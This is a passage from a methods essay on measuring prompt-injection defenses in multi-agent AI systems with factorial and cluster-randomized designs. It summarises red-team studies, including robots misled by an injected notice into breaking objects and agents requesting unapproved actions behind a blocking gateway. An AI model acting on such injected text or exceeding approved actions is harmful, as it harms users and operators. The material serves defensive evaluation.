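Separate rates in the middle row for hardened and unhardened agents let evaluators calculate all four effects with the filter off and again with it on.

Two treatments interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. In this example, whether they interact depends on the scale. The filter always removes 60% of compromises, so there is no interaction in relative terms. In absolute terms the interaction is large, because the filter's benefit shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3 as more agents are hardened. A company that wants to know how many incidents a filter will prevent needs the absolute figures. Publishing all six rates lets readers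 use either scale.

Some interactions appear on both scales. A filter and a hardened agent might block the same crude attacks, so that the filter removes 60% of compromises in an unhardened network but only 10% in a hardened one. If a safeguard completely stops agents from passing the attack to one another, it also eliminates the indirect effect of hardening, because a hardened agent can no longer protect its neighbours. An evaluator who tested hardening only with this safeguard on would correctly find no indirect effect, but the result would be misleading about what would happen if the safeguard failed.

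In a design with two settings for each treatment and equal numbers of runs in all four combinations, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either treatment's average effect. Evaluators therefore need four times as many runs to measure the interaction as precisely as either average effect.

### The arm missing from the Dhaka trial

A cholera trial in Dhaka, Bangladesh, tested an individual treatment with and without a change to people's surroundings. Qadri, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and effectiveness of oral cholera vaccine in an urban endemic setting*, divided poor districts into 90 clusters of about 3,000 people each. They randomly assigned 30 clusters to an oral cholera vaccine, 30 to the vaccine plus a hygiene program, and 30 to neither. Community health workers in the hygiene program supplied hand-washing stations and dispensers of chlorine for drinking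 water. About 65% of residents in the vaccine clusters received both doses.

The researchers counted cases of severe cholera over two years among all residents, vaccinated or not, so the results are overall effects.

| | No hygiene program | Hygiene program |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 106 cases among 80,056 people | Not tested |
| Vaccine | 65 cases among 94,675 people (37% protection) | 55 cases among 92,539 people (45% protection) |

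Adding the hygiene program to the vaccine reduced the remaining risk by about 13% (1 − 0.55/0.63), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.50). This figure estimates what hygiene adds in vaccinated clusters. Qadri and colleagues point out that it does not show what hygiene would do by itself, and that a full factorial design with four groups would have required a much larger trial.

The three filled cells are consistent with very different values for the empty one. If hygiene alone gave 13% protection, the two treatments would work independently. If it gave 45%, the vaccine would add nothing where the hygiene program was in place. If it gave none, hygiene would help only alongside the vaccine. An agent evaluation would have the same gap if it compared only undefended networks, hardened networks, and hardened networks with a filter. It could show what the filter adds to hardening,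 but not whether the filter alone would be enough.

Chowdhury, Aziz and colleagues (2023), in *The interplay between WASH practices and vaccination with oral cholera vaccines*, later tried to fill the gap with data from the same trial. They left out the clusters with the hygiene program and compared households that already differed in hygiene. About a quarter of residents lived in households with better hygiene, which mainly meant treating their drinking water and having a nearby or private source. The table gives severe cholera cases per 100,000 person-years.

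| | Worse household hygiene | Better household hygiene |
|---|---|---|
| Control clusters | 115 | 54 |
| Vaccine clusters | 58 | 54 |

After adjustment for other differences, better hygiene alone was associated with 48% protection, living in a vaccine cluster alone with 46%, and both together with 48%. If the two had worked independently, together they would have given 72% protection (1 − 0.52 × 0.54), which is above the 95% confidence interval for the combination (16% to 67%). On this evidence, either one roughly halves the risk, and adding the other gives no further protection.

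That conclusion is uncertain because nobody randomized household hygiene, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not consider the question settled. They also defined better hygiene using the household features that best predicted severe cholera in half of the control households. This could exaggerate the benefit of hygiene in control clusters, although the definition predicted cholera about equally well in the other half. Results for people who actually received two doses point the other way, with protection rising from 39% for better hygiene alone to 57% for the vaccine alone and 63% for both. The 63% figure is based on only seven cases.

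The original trial included a check that agent evaluators could copy. Everyone knew which clusters had the vaccine, and this might have affected who went to hospital. So the researchers also counted cases of diarrhoea caused by a type of *E. coli*, which the vaccine should not prevent. In the vaccine-only clusters, the vaccine's apparent protection against this diarrhoea was 1%, so bias probably does not explain the protection against cholera. Evaluators of a message filter could include an attack that arrives by a route the filter does not cover. If that attack also succeeds less often with the filter on, something else must differ between the two sets of runs.

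### Exposure, execution and recovery

Safeguards can change whether an agent receives the attack, whether its harmful action takes effect, or how long it stays compromised. Each type produces a different pattern in the data.

| What the safeguard changes | Examples | What should fall | What should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Message filter, separate contexts, signed messages | Agents that receive the attack | Chance that an agent acts on the attack once it receives it |
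| Execution | Permission gateway, limits on tools | Share of attempted actions that take effect | Share of exposed agents that attempt the action |
| Recovery | Quarantine, correction notices, memory cleaning | Time that agents remain compromised | Agents compromised at first |

Evaluators can check their results against the last column. For example, if attempts also fall when a gateway is on, agents may be reading its refusals and giving up. A safeguard can belong to more than one type. A monitor that raises an alarm reduces exposure if the system holds back suspicious messages, and helps recovery if the system resets the agent that sent them.

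### Separate model calls for each robot

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) shows what an exposure safeguard can and can't do in an experiment with simulated robots. Two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put food in a fridge. Normally, a single call to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the next action for both robots. The attacker's text, added only to Alice's observations, looked like a kitchen notice and claimed that a mug and an egg were contaminated and should be broken. The safeguard made a separate call for each robot, containing only that robot's observations.

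| Average of five runs | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which Bob took a harmful action | 60% | 0% |
| Harmful actions by Bob | 3.4 | 0 |
| Harmful actions by Alice | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Share of the two attack steps completed by the team | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Separate calls stopped the attack from reaching Bob through Alice's observations, but they did not make either robot more resistant. Alice carried out more harmful actions than before, because the shared call had been assigning most of them to Bob. When the notice appeared in both robots' observations, Bob took harmful actions in every run, even with separate calls. A robot working alone completed 0.70 of the same attack, so the remaining 0.50 is roughly what one exposed robot might do without any safeguard.

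With five runs per setting, a difference of three runs to none could be chance. But Nagaraja and colleagues had earlier run the same attack with the shared call, and Bob took harmful actions in all five runs. Combined, the results are eight of ten runs against none of five, a difference that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Bob's zero reflects some resistance as well as the separate calls. The robots still shared a planner and a memory, and in three of the five runs with separate calls, the planner added harmful steps, such as breaking the mug, to Bob's list of subtasks. This exposed Bob to the attack indirectly, but Bob's calls followed the original task. An attack written for the shared memory reached Bob's prompt in all five runs and led to a harmful action in one.

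The order of information in the shared call also affected whether an attack spread between robots. With two robots, an attack in Alice's observations led to harmful actions by Bob, whose observations came later in the prompt, but an attack in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, an attack on the first affected each of the others in 60% of runs, while an attack on the last affected neither. Evaluators comparing safeguards should therefore keep the order of agents the same or vary it deliberately.

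All the robots used the same unhardened model, so the experiment covers only two of the six cells in the factorial design. Testing both call arrangements with a more robust model would show whether separating the calls still helps when the exposed robot usually resists the attack.

### A gateway that refused every request

A second experiment shows how an execution safeguard can hide complete failure by the agents behind it. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) built a network of 12 agents, all using the small model Qwen3-4B. Agents acting as researchers, verifiers, publishers and coordinators prepared short reports about events or resources. An adversarial agent sent one researcher three misleading reports, which the legitimate agents could then repeat. A gateway outside the agents kept its own record of which actions the user had approved.

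After the misleading reports had spread, Boots tested several ways of correcting them in 30 matched sets of runs. With every method, all 90 coordinators (three in each of the 30 networks) requested an action that the user had not approved. The gateway blocked every request. The score would be 0% if it counted completed actions and 100% if it counted attempted ones.

The gateway's perfect result was certain in advance because it was programmed to refuse anything outside its record of approvals. A real gateway's record can be wrong or incomplete. Not all of the 100% can be attributed to the attack, because the agents also made mistakes without one. Of 70 networks that received no misleading reports, only 38 met every requirement for completing the task safely. Evaluators who count attempts need runs without an attack to find out how many would have happened anyway.

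The corrections tested two recovery measures in a small, complete factorial experiment. The first measure named the later reports that had relied on the misleading source, as well as the source itself. The second reminded agents which actions the user had approved. All 12 agents received a correction in each of the four combinations. The table shows the share of agents whose decisions were still invalid afterwards.

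| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Correction names only the source | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Correction also names later reports | 8.1% | 10.6% |

Naming the later reports reduced invalid decisions by 6.4 points without the reminder (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests) and by 4.4 points with it (p = 0.059). The data do not show that the reminder changed this benefit, even though only the first result is statistically significant. The difference between the two effects (the interaction) is just 1.9 points, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily (4.2 to 8.9 and 1.7 to 7.5).

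These measures improved the agents' factual decisions but did not reduce their requests for unapproved actions, which stayed at 90 out of 90. An evaluator who recorded only factual recovery would have missed this.

### Scoring attempts and completed actions separately

The rate of completed attacks is a product of three factors:

completed = (reached the agent) × (attempted once reached) × (took effect once attempted)

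Suppose the fraudulent payment instruction reaches the office team's payments agent in 40 of 100 runs, the agent attempts the transfer in 30 of those, and the gateway lets 3 through. The completed rate is then 40% × 75% × 10% = 3%. Another team with no gateway could have the same completed rate if its more robust payments agent attempted the transfer in only 3 of the 40 runs. Turning off the first team's gateway would raise its completed rate from 3% to 30%.

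The last factor varied widely across published experiments. It was zero in the network Boots tested. In the robot experiments, nearly every attempted action took effect, and the simulator rejected an attempt in only one run. Progent, the policy check that Zhang and colleagues tested, let most harmful calls through.

Evaluators should count both the total number of attempts and the number of agents that made at least one. An agent that is refused may try again many times, which raises the total without any new compromise. Agents can also repeat actions without being refused. When Nagaraja and colleagues attacked only Bob, the robot made an average of 6.6 harmful actions per run, although the attack had only two steps.

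Instead of running every network twice, evaluators can let the gateway record its decisions without enforcing them. If the actions are simulated, a single run then shows what the agent attempted and which attempts the gateway would have stopped. This works only up to the first attempt the gateway would have stopped, because a real refusal might have led the agent to try something else. Evaluators still need runs with the gateway switched on to see what agents do after a refusal.

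### Four safeguards at once

Developers usually install several safeguards together, so their effects may overlap. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested four defenses in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents: signing messages so that agents could verify where they came from, checking all text entering or leaving an agent, limiting each agent to the tools its role required, and monitoring communication for unusual patterns. The study used 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted role.

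The table gives success rates for four groups of attacks. The last column averages the 14 types.

| Safeguards | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from instructions in prompts | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Text checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
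| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four safeguards, but the rates for the four groups average 3.2%. Some rates are also impossible given the stated number of attempts. For example, 4.6% of 200 attempts would be 9.2 successes. The figures are best treated as approximate.

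Evaluators can't add up the safeguards' separate effects. Used alone, the four safeguards reduced the average attack success rate by 10.2, 13.1, 5.1 and 9.5 percentage points. These reductions total 37.9 points, more than the original 31.2% success rate, so more than one safeguard must have stopped some of the same attacks.

The results also provide little information about the models' own robustness. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, but published only the highest success rate for each attack. These figures would not show whether one model had resisted most attacks unaided. Publishing the results for each model would have made the experiment factorial, with the model as the agent-level treatment.

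The safeguards had modest drawbacks in this test. They added about 0.2 seconds to a 4.8-second workflow, and the text checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate content. Evaluators should record such delays and false flags in every cell of a factorial design.

### Dividing the credit between model and safeguards

Anthropic has published figures that complete a small factorial table for its browser agent. In 2025 it tested several models against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The safeguards scan web content for injected instructions and change the model's behavior when they detect an attack. They still count as network-level safeguards under the practical test given earlier, because they do not move with the model to another product.

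| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 alone to Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards lowers the attack success rate from 13.8% to 1.4%, a drop of 12.4 percentage points. How much of this drop is due to the better model depends on which change comes first. Upgrading the model first lowers the rate to 8.0%, a drop of 5.8 points. If the safeguards are added first, they lower the rate to 1.9%, and the model upgrade then removes only 0.5 points.

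The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each contribution over every possible order:

- Model: (5.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 3.15 points
- Safeguards: (11.9 + 6.6) / 2 = 9.25 points

The two shares add up to the full 12.4-point reduction, but the rule does not identify which defense stopped each attack. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, and a defense never makes a failed attack succeed. Sonnet alone would let 138 through, and Opus with safeguards would let 14 through, so the two changes together stop 124. Stopping 66 of these requires the safeguards, because they would get past Opus alone. Stopping another 5 requires the better model, because they would get past Sonnet with safeguards. Either change alone would stop the remaining 53, and the Shapley value credits half of them to each change, which is a reasonable convention.

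The division also depends on the starting point and on which safeguards are available.

| Change to Opus 4.5 from | Safeguards added | Total reduction | Credit to model | Credit to safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Improved | 12.4 points | 3.15 (25%) | 9.25 (75%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Older | 6.2 points | 4.5 (73%) | 1.7 (27%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | Improved | 10.6 points | 2.5 (24%) | 8.1 (76%) |

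The upgrade from Sonnet to Opus is credited with 73% of the reduction under the older safeguards and 25% under the improved ones, although the models are the same in both cases. The model's share also depends on the scale. Applying the same averaging to proportional reductions, using logarithms, lowers its share in the first row from 25% to 19%.

A company making a decision usually needs one of the original comparisons. Removing the improved safeguards from Opus 4.5 would let 66 more attacks through per 1,000, and going back to Sonnet 4.5 while keeping those safeguards would let 5 more through. A company that wants to use Opus 4.5 in a product without safeguards needs the 8.0% rate.

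The figure of 5 per 1,000 is also uncertain. Anthropic made roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts to measure each rate, so the difference would have a margin of error of about 7 per 1,000 if the attempts were independent. The true margin is wider because repeated attempts in the same environment are not fully independent. The attacker also adapted to each configuration, so the 1,000 attacks in the example were not the same ones each time. The test covered only single agents, so it can't show whether safeguards stop an attack from spreading between agents.

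Four safeguards have 24 possible orders and 16 possible combinations. Paul and Nandy published results for only 6 of the combinations, so nobody can calculate Shapley values from their data without assuming results for the other 10.

### Safeguards around newer models

The effect of safeguards varies greatly between products and measures. In the results VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by only 27%. With Opus 4.5, the improved browser safeguards reduced the success rate by 82%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on success within 200 attempts and the second on success per attack.

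Safeguards are harder to measure on very robust models because attacks may never succeed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0% in 129 test scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. When the measured rate is zero, evaluators can't tell how much safeguards would add to a model tested alone, or how a model tested with safeguards would do without them. They would need attacks strong enough to succeed sometimes in every test condition.

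Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Comparing the two would therefore hold the model constant and vary the safeguards. But these safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing the model, so the comparison may be of little use for measuring protection against prompt injection.

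The comparison can show how much safeguards reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Some safeguards also replace the model. When Fable 5's safeguards intervened, they could divert a task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks.

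When a safeguard diverts tasks to a fallback model, switching it on also changes which model is under test, which undermines a simple factorial design. paddo reports that in the attack tests in Fable 5.1's system card, every successful attack was on the fallback model. An evaluator who looked only at the product's name would attribute them all to Fable 5.1. Evaluators should therefore log which model produced each response and report each model's results separately. The diverted tasks probably differ from the rest, so evaluators should also give the same tasks to both models directly.

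### Comparing models through public services

Outside evaluators often reach a model through its developer's public endpoint, which may have safeguards they can't see or switch off. In tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually declined and explained what was suspicious. An empty response could come from the model or from a safeguard around it, and it counts the same in the safety score as an explained refusal.

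Hidden safeguards can bias a comparison in either direction. In Anthropic's published Gray Swan results, only the other companies' models may have had added safeguards. If OpenAI's service includes a filter that stops half the attacks that would otherwise succeed, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 20% after 15 attempts would be 40% for the model alone. Such a filter would make Sol look more robust than it is, so it can't explain Opus 5's lead.

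Applying safeguards only to the tester's own model would exaggerate its advantage. Using the browser figures, a developer could compare Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards (1.4%) to Haiku 4.5 alone (12.0%) and report an 88% lower rate. Without safeguards on either model, Opus 4.5's rate is 33% lower.

Evaluators can fairly compare complete products, each with its normal safeguards, or models, each with none. They can test products through public services, but the results need a date because companies can change their safeguards at any time. Testing models without safeguards requires either the developers' cooperation or models with public weights, which evaluators can run on their own computers. Testing one company's bare model against another company's protected product is not a fair comparison of either the models or the products.

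## Assigning defenses to whole networks

How evaluators choose which agents to harden determines which of the four effects they can measure. They can randomize single agents, whole networks, or networks first and then the agents inside them.

If evaluators randomize individual agents and give every network the same coverage, they can measure only the direct effect, because they have no unhardened networks for comparison. If they harden every agent in some networks and none in the rest, as in most existing experiments, they can measure only the total and overall effects at full coverage.

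The Kolkata typhoid vaccine trial fell between these two designs, because the researchers randomized clusters but residents decided whether to be vaccinated. According to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, such trials can estimate the indirect, total and overall effects, but estimating the direct effect generally requires further assumptions. An agent evaluation has the same limit if evaluators randomize networks but developers choose which agents to harden.

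In a two-stage design, chance decides both. Evaluators randomly assign each network to a coverage level, then randomly choose agents within it.

| How evaluators assign hardening | Direct | Indirect | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents, same coverage in every network | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random networks, all agents or none | No | No | At 100% coverage | At 100% coverage |
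| Random networks, developers choose the agents | Only with further assumptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random networks, then random agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row also requires evaluators to know which agents in the unhardened networks the developers would have chosen.

Hudgens and Halloran proposed the two-stage design for vaccines, but *Designs for Vaccine Studies* reports no known vaccine trial that has used it. Researchers did use it in a health program in Honduras, described in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, where they randomized villages to a dosage and then households within each village. *Spillover benefit of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV prevention* simulated a two-stage trial of preventive HIV medication on a computer, which is closer to what agent evaluators would do.

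Both studies assume that a person's outcome depends on how many neighbours receive the treatment, not which ones. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes this assumption as widely used. It may be reasonable for households in a village, but it is false for the office team, where the result depends on which agent the developers harden. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) explains that researchers can estimate the direct and indirect effects without the assumption, but need some other assumption to calculate valid margins of error. Agent evaluators can avoid this problem by running the same network under many patterns of hardening.

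### A protocol for an agent evaluation

The following protocol applies the two-stage design to the office team.

1. Define the network. Here it is one complete run of the team, with its four agents, their tools, memories and inboxes, and all the messages between them.
2. Define the outcome. An agent counts as compromised if it acts on the fraudulent payment request or passes it on as genuine. Evaluators also log whether the request reached each agent, whether any transfer was attempted or completed, and whether the team finished its legitimate work.
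3. Write the scenarios. Each one specifies a legitimate task, the text of the attack and the agent that receives it. Evaluators fix all three before anyone decides which agents to harden.
4. Draw the coverage. Evaluators randomly assign runs to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, or run every scenario at all five levels.
5. Draw the agents. At 25% coverage, each agent has a separate 25% chance of being hardened, whatever its role. Agents that the draw leaves out get a neutral prompt of the same length as the protective one.
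6. Cross coverage with the safeguard. Running all five levels with the permission gateway on and off gives ten kinds of network, which keeps the gateway's protection apart from that of hardening.
7. Reset everything. Each run starts from the same saved copy of the memories, files, inboxes and account permissions. Evaluators run the ten kinds of network in random order, so that a change in the model provider's service doesn't affect one kind more than another.
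8. Score without knowing the arm. Evaluators remove the protective prompts and the gateway's settings from the logs before a person or a model judges them. A hardened agent's wording may still give it away, so judges should also guess which arm each log came from. If they guess well, evaluators should rely more on outcomes that need no judgement, such as attempted transfers.

When agents are assigned defenses by separate draws, the number of hardened agents varies between runs. At 25% coverage, a team of four will have no hardened agents in about 32% of runs (0.75⁴). Evaluators should keep these runs, because if they discard them, an agent's own status again carries information about its teammates, the problem Eck and colleagues found with fixed numbers.

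Separate draws also balance hardening across roles only on average. In a team of four, evaluators can make the balance exact by running all 16 patterns of hardening equally often and weighting the results. At coverage c, a pattern with k hardened agents gets a weight of c^k × (1 − c)^(4−k). At 25% coverage, the pattern with no hardened agents gets 32% of the weight and the pattern with four gets 0.4%. Evaluators can reweight the same runs to get results for every coverage level. Larger teams have too many patterns to run them all, so evaluators would have to sample them.

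The next table shows the effects, in percentage points, that the protocol would measure in the office team. It uses the earlier assumptions, including that hardening never fails.

| Coverage | Unhardened agents compromised | All agents compromised | Direct | Indirect | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | – | – | – | – |
| 25% | 58% | 43% | 58 | 17 | 75 | 32 |
| 50% | 44% | 22% | 44 | 31 | 75 | 53 |
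| 75% | 33% | 8% | 33 | 42 | 75 | 67 |
| 100% | – | 0% | – | – | 75 | 75 |

Unhardened agents had a 58% risk here, compared with 50% when exactly one random agent was hardened at the same coverage. With separate draws, an unhardened agent has 0.75 hardened teammates on average, whereas hardening exactly one agent always gives it one.

The averages also hide large differences between roles. The attack succeeds against an unhardened mail agent at every coverage level, because the email reaches that agent first. For an unhardened payments agent, the risk drops from 100% when no agents are hardened to 6% at 75% coverage, because the request then gets past both the mail agent and the coordinator only one time in 16. Evaluators should therefore publish results by role as well as overall.

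### Where the attack enters and which agent gets the defense

Sending the attack only to unhardened agents changes what evaluators measure. They might want to do this because they learn little about how an attack spreads if it stops at the first agent.

Suppose a network has eight agents that never communicate, and an attacker emails one of them. The developers harden six of the agents with a protective prompt, but the prompt is useless, so any agent that gets the email falls for it. If the attacker picks an agent at random, every agent has a 12.5% risk and all four effects are correctly zero. If the evaluators instead pick at random between the two unhardened agents, each of those has a 50% risk and the others have none. The direct effect is then 100%, although the prompt does nothing. The indirect effect is −300%, because the unhardened agents have four times the risk they would have in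 a network with no hardening.

Even a perfect defense would show zero overall effect in the same test if the email always goes to an unhardened agent, because the email compromises one agent per network with or without the defense. With six agents fully protected, an attacker who picks at random would fail 75% of the time.

Evaluators can still ask how far an attack spreads once it has compromised an unhardened agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied something similar when they paired an infected agent that had no warning with a fresh agent that had one. In a larger network, evaluators should choose the first victim in advance, leave it unhardened at every coverage level, and exclude it from the compromise rates. Coverage then refers to the remaining agents. The results don't measure how often hardening prevents the initial compromise.

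Hardening only the central agent changes the question in a different way. Suppose a team has one orchestrator and seven specialists, and an attack enters through a random specialist, passes to the orchestrator and from there reaches everyone. Hardening again never fails. With no hardening, all eight agents are compromised. If the developers harden one agent at random, the average falls to 5.4. If they always harden the orchestrator, it falls to 1. Coverage is 12.5% in both cases, but the overall effect is a 33% reduction in compromised agents with random hardening and an 88% reduction with the orchestrator hardened. The overall effect has a definite value only for a given way of assigning the treatment, which *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) calls an awkward feature.

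If evaluators always harden the orchestrator, they also cannot measure the direct effect, because no network has both a hardened and an unhardened orchestrator. They can still compare each role with the same role in unhardened networks, which gives a total effect for orchestrators and an indirect effect for specialists. Both are useful to a company that plans to harden only its orchestrators.

### Networks that evaluators can't separate

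The protocol needs many separate networks, but some populations of agents form a single network. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents on the social network Moltbook, where any agent can comment on another's posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how the platform's setup file has every agent fetch the same file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow its instructions. An attacker who changed the file on the server could reach agents in every part of the network at once.

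Which agents count as neighbours depends on how the network is defined. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) builds two networks from Moltbook data, one linking agents that took part in the same discussions and one linking agents to those they commented on. Neighbourhoods also overlap, since one agent's contacts have contacts of their own. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out that a two-stage design may not be feasible when neighbourhoods overlap, because the groups share members.

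One solution is to keep the single network and classify each agent by the treatment around it. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, call the rule for doing this an exposure mapping. It assigns each agent a category based on the full list of who received the treatment and the agent's position in the network. Their main example has four categories, depending on whether a person receives the treatment and whether at least one of their contacts does. "Exposure" here means exposure to the treatment, which for agents is hardening, not the attack.

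Because the experimenters control the randomization, they can calculate each agent's chance of being in each category. The table lists these chances for a platform where each agent independently has a 10% chance of being hardened.

| Category | Agent with 5 contacts | Agent with 40 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened, no hardened contacts | 53% | 1.3% |
| Unhardened, some hardened contacts | 37% | 89% |
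| Hardened, no hardened contacts | 5.9% | 0.15% |
| Hardened, some hardened contacts | 4.1% | 9.9% |

Well-connected agents rarely appear in some categories, so a simple average would underrepresent them. Aronow and Samii correct for this by dividing each outcome by the agent's chance of being in its category. This removes the bias but can make results very unstable. In their simulation with friendship data from American schools, a student with 39 friends had a 0.067% chance of receiving the treatment while no friend did, in which case the student's outcome would be multiplied by about 1,500.

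The method also depends on choosing the right categories. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) notes that the main theoretical results assume the experimenters have done so. For an attack that spreads, categories based on immediate contacts are almost certainly wrong, because hardening an agent three steps away can stop the attack before it arrives. Aronow and Samii show that the estimate is then an average over the different situations within a category, weighted by how likely the experiment was to produce each one. That average is still meaningful, but it might change if the evaluators repeated the experiment at another coverage level.

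### Cutting a network into clusters

Another solution is to divide the network into clusters with relatively few links between them and randomize the clusters. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph cluster randomization*, developed this method for testing new features on social networks such as Facebook, where a user's response may depend on whether friends have the feature too. They wanted to compare outcomes when everyone has the feature with outcomes when nobody does. For agents, the same comparison gives the overall effect of a defense at 100% coverage.

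An agent provides clean information about the fully hardened world if it and all its contacts are hardened. If a separate coin flip decides whether each agent is hardened, an agent with nine contacts has a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰) of meeting this condition. If the agent and its contacts fall into two clusters, and each cluster gets one coin flip, the chance is 1 in 4.

Large clusters have a drawback, because they leave the experiment with fewer independent units. Ugander and colleagues calculated the variance of the estimate for users arranged in a circle, each influenced only by their two immediate neighbors. With c users per cluster, the variance is proportional to c/2 + 2 + 4/c when c is at least 2.

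| Users per cluster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative variance | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 17.1 |

Clusters of three work best in this example because three is the size of one user's neighbourhood. The example has no bias because influence stops at the next user. An attack can travel further, so an agent near the edge of a hardened cluster may still be harmed by an attack that spreads from the unhardened cluster next to it. Larger clusters reduce this bias but increase the variance. Experimenters can also loosen the definition of a clean observation, for instance by requiring only 80% of an agent's contacts to be hardened. This yields more usable data but adds bias, and Ugander and colleagues consider the trade-off sometimes worthwhile.

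Real networks are much harder to divide than a circle. In *Journey to the Centre of Cluster*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that only 8% of users in a Facebook network were interior, meaning that all their contacts were in their own cluster. On another platform, with about a billion users, interior users also differed from the rest in how active they were. Interior agents would probably have fewer contacts and meet fewer attacks, so results based on them could understate how far an attack spreads.

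*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou handles the problem. Kuaishou's method penalizes large clusters and splits any that exceed a limit, typically 0.1% to 1% of all users, so there are at least 100 clusters to randomize. It then uses data on users' earlier behavior to recover some of the precision lost by randomizing clusters.

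Even a modest number of links between clusters can bias estimates. *Causal message-passing for experiments with unknown and general network interference* simulated networks in which about 15% of connections crossed cluster boundaries, and found significant bias in standard estimates. In such networks, hardening all of a cluster or none of it may not be the best design. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) studied designs that assign clusters to different coverage levels, and found that when influence crosses cluster boundaries, neither all-or-none coverage nor equal coverage everywhere is necessarily the most accurate.

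### Platforms that mix people and agents

On an open platform, evaluators may not know which accounts are agents. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method for estimating a treatment's effect on human users when both the account types and the connections are hidden. The method requires only a probability that each account is human, which could come from a bot detector.

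The experimenters treat random accounts over several periods. They form groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and in how much treatment they received, and track each group's average outcome. They use these averages to fit an equation that predicts the next period's outcome from the current treatment, the previous outcome and the share of humans. They then use the equation to project outcomes for humans if every account received the treatment and if none did. The difference between the two projections is the effect on humans of treating every account, including any effect that reaches them through other accounts.

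Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the bots, with different prompts and settings. The treatment showed accounts "success stories" meant to counteract the bots' activity, and the method accurately estimated its effect on the humans. A platform could use the same method to estimate whether hardening its agents protects human users, or set the share of humans to zero to estimate the effect on the agents.

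The method may suit security tests less well than engagement tests. Its theory assumes a very large population in which each account has only a tiny influence on any other. An attack that spreads through one very popular agent would break this assumption. The method also estimates only the difference between full coverage and no coverage, so it would not separate the direct and indirect effects of a partial rollout.

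### Following outbreaks as they happen

Evaluators can attack every network in a laboratory, but successful attacks may be so rare in real use that evaluators learn almost nothing from a randomized trial. If an attack reaches one team in 500 during the study, a trial with 1,000 teams would include two attacked teams on average, one in each group.

Epidemiologists faced this problem during the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. By the time vaccine trials were ready, transmission was falling, so researchers in Guinea ran their trial where the virus was still spreading. Whenever doctors confirmed a case, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, who together formed a ring. They then randomly assigned the whole ring to be vaccinated either immediately or after 21 days.

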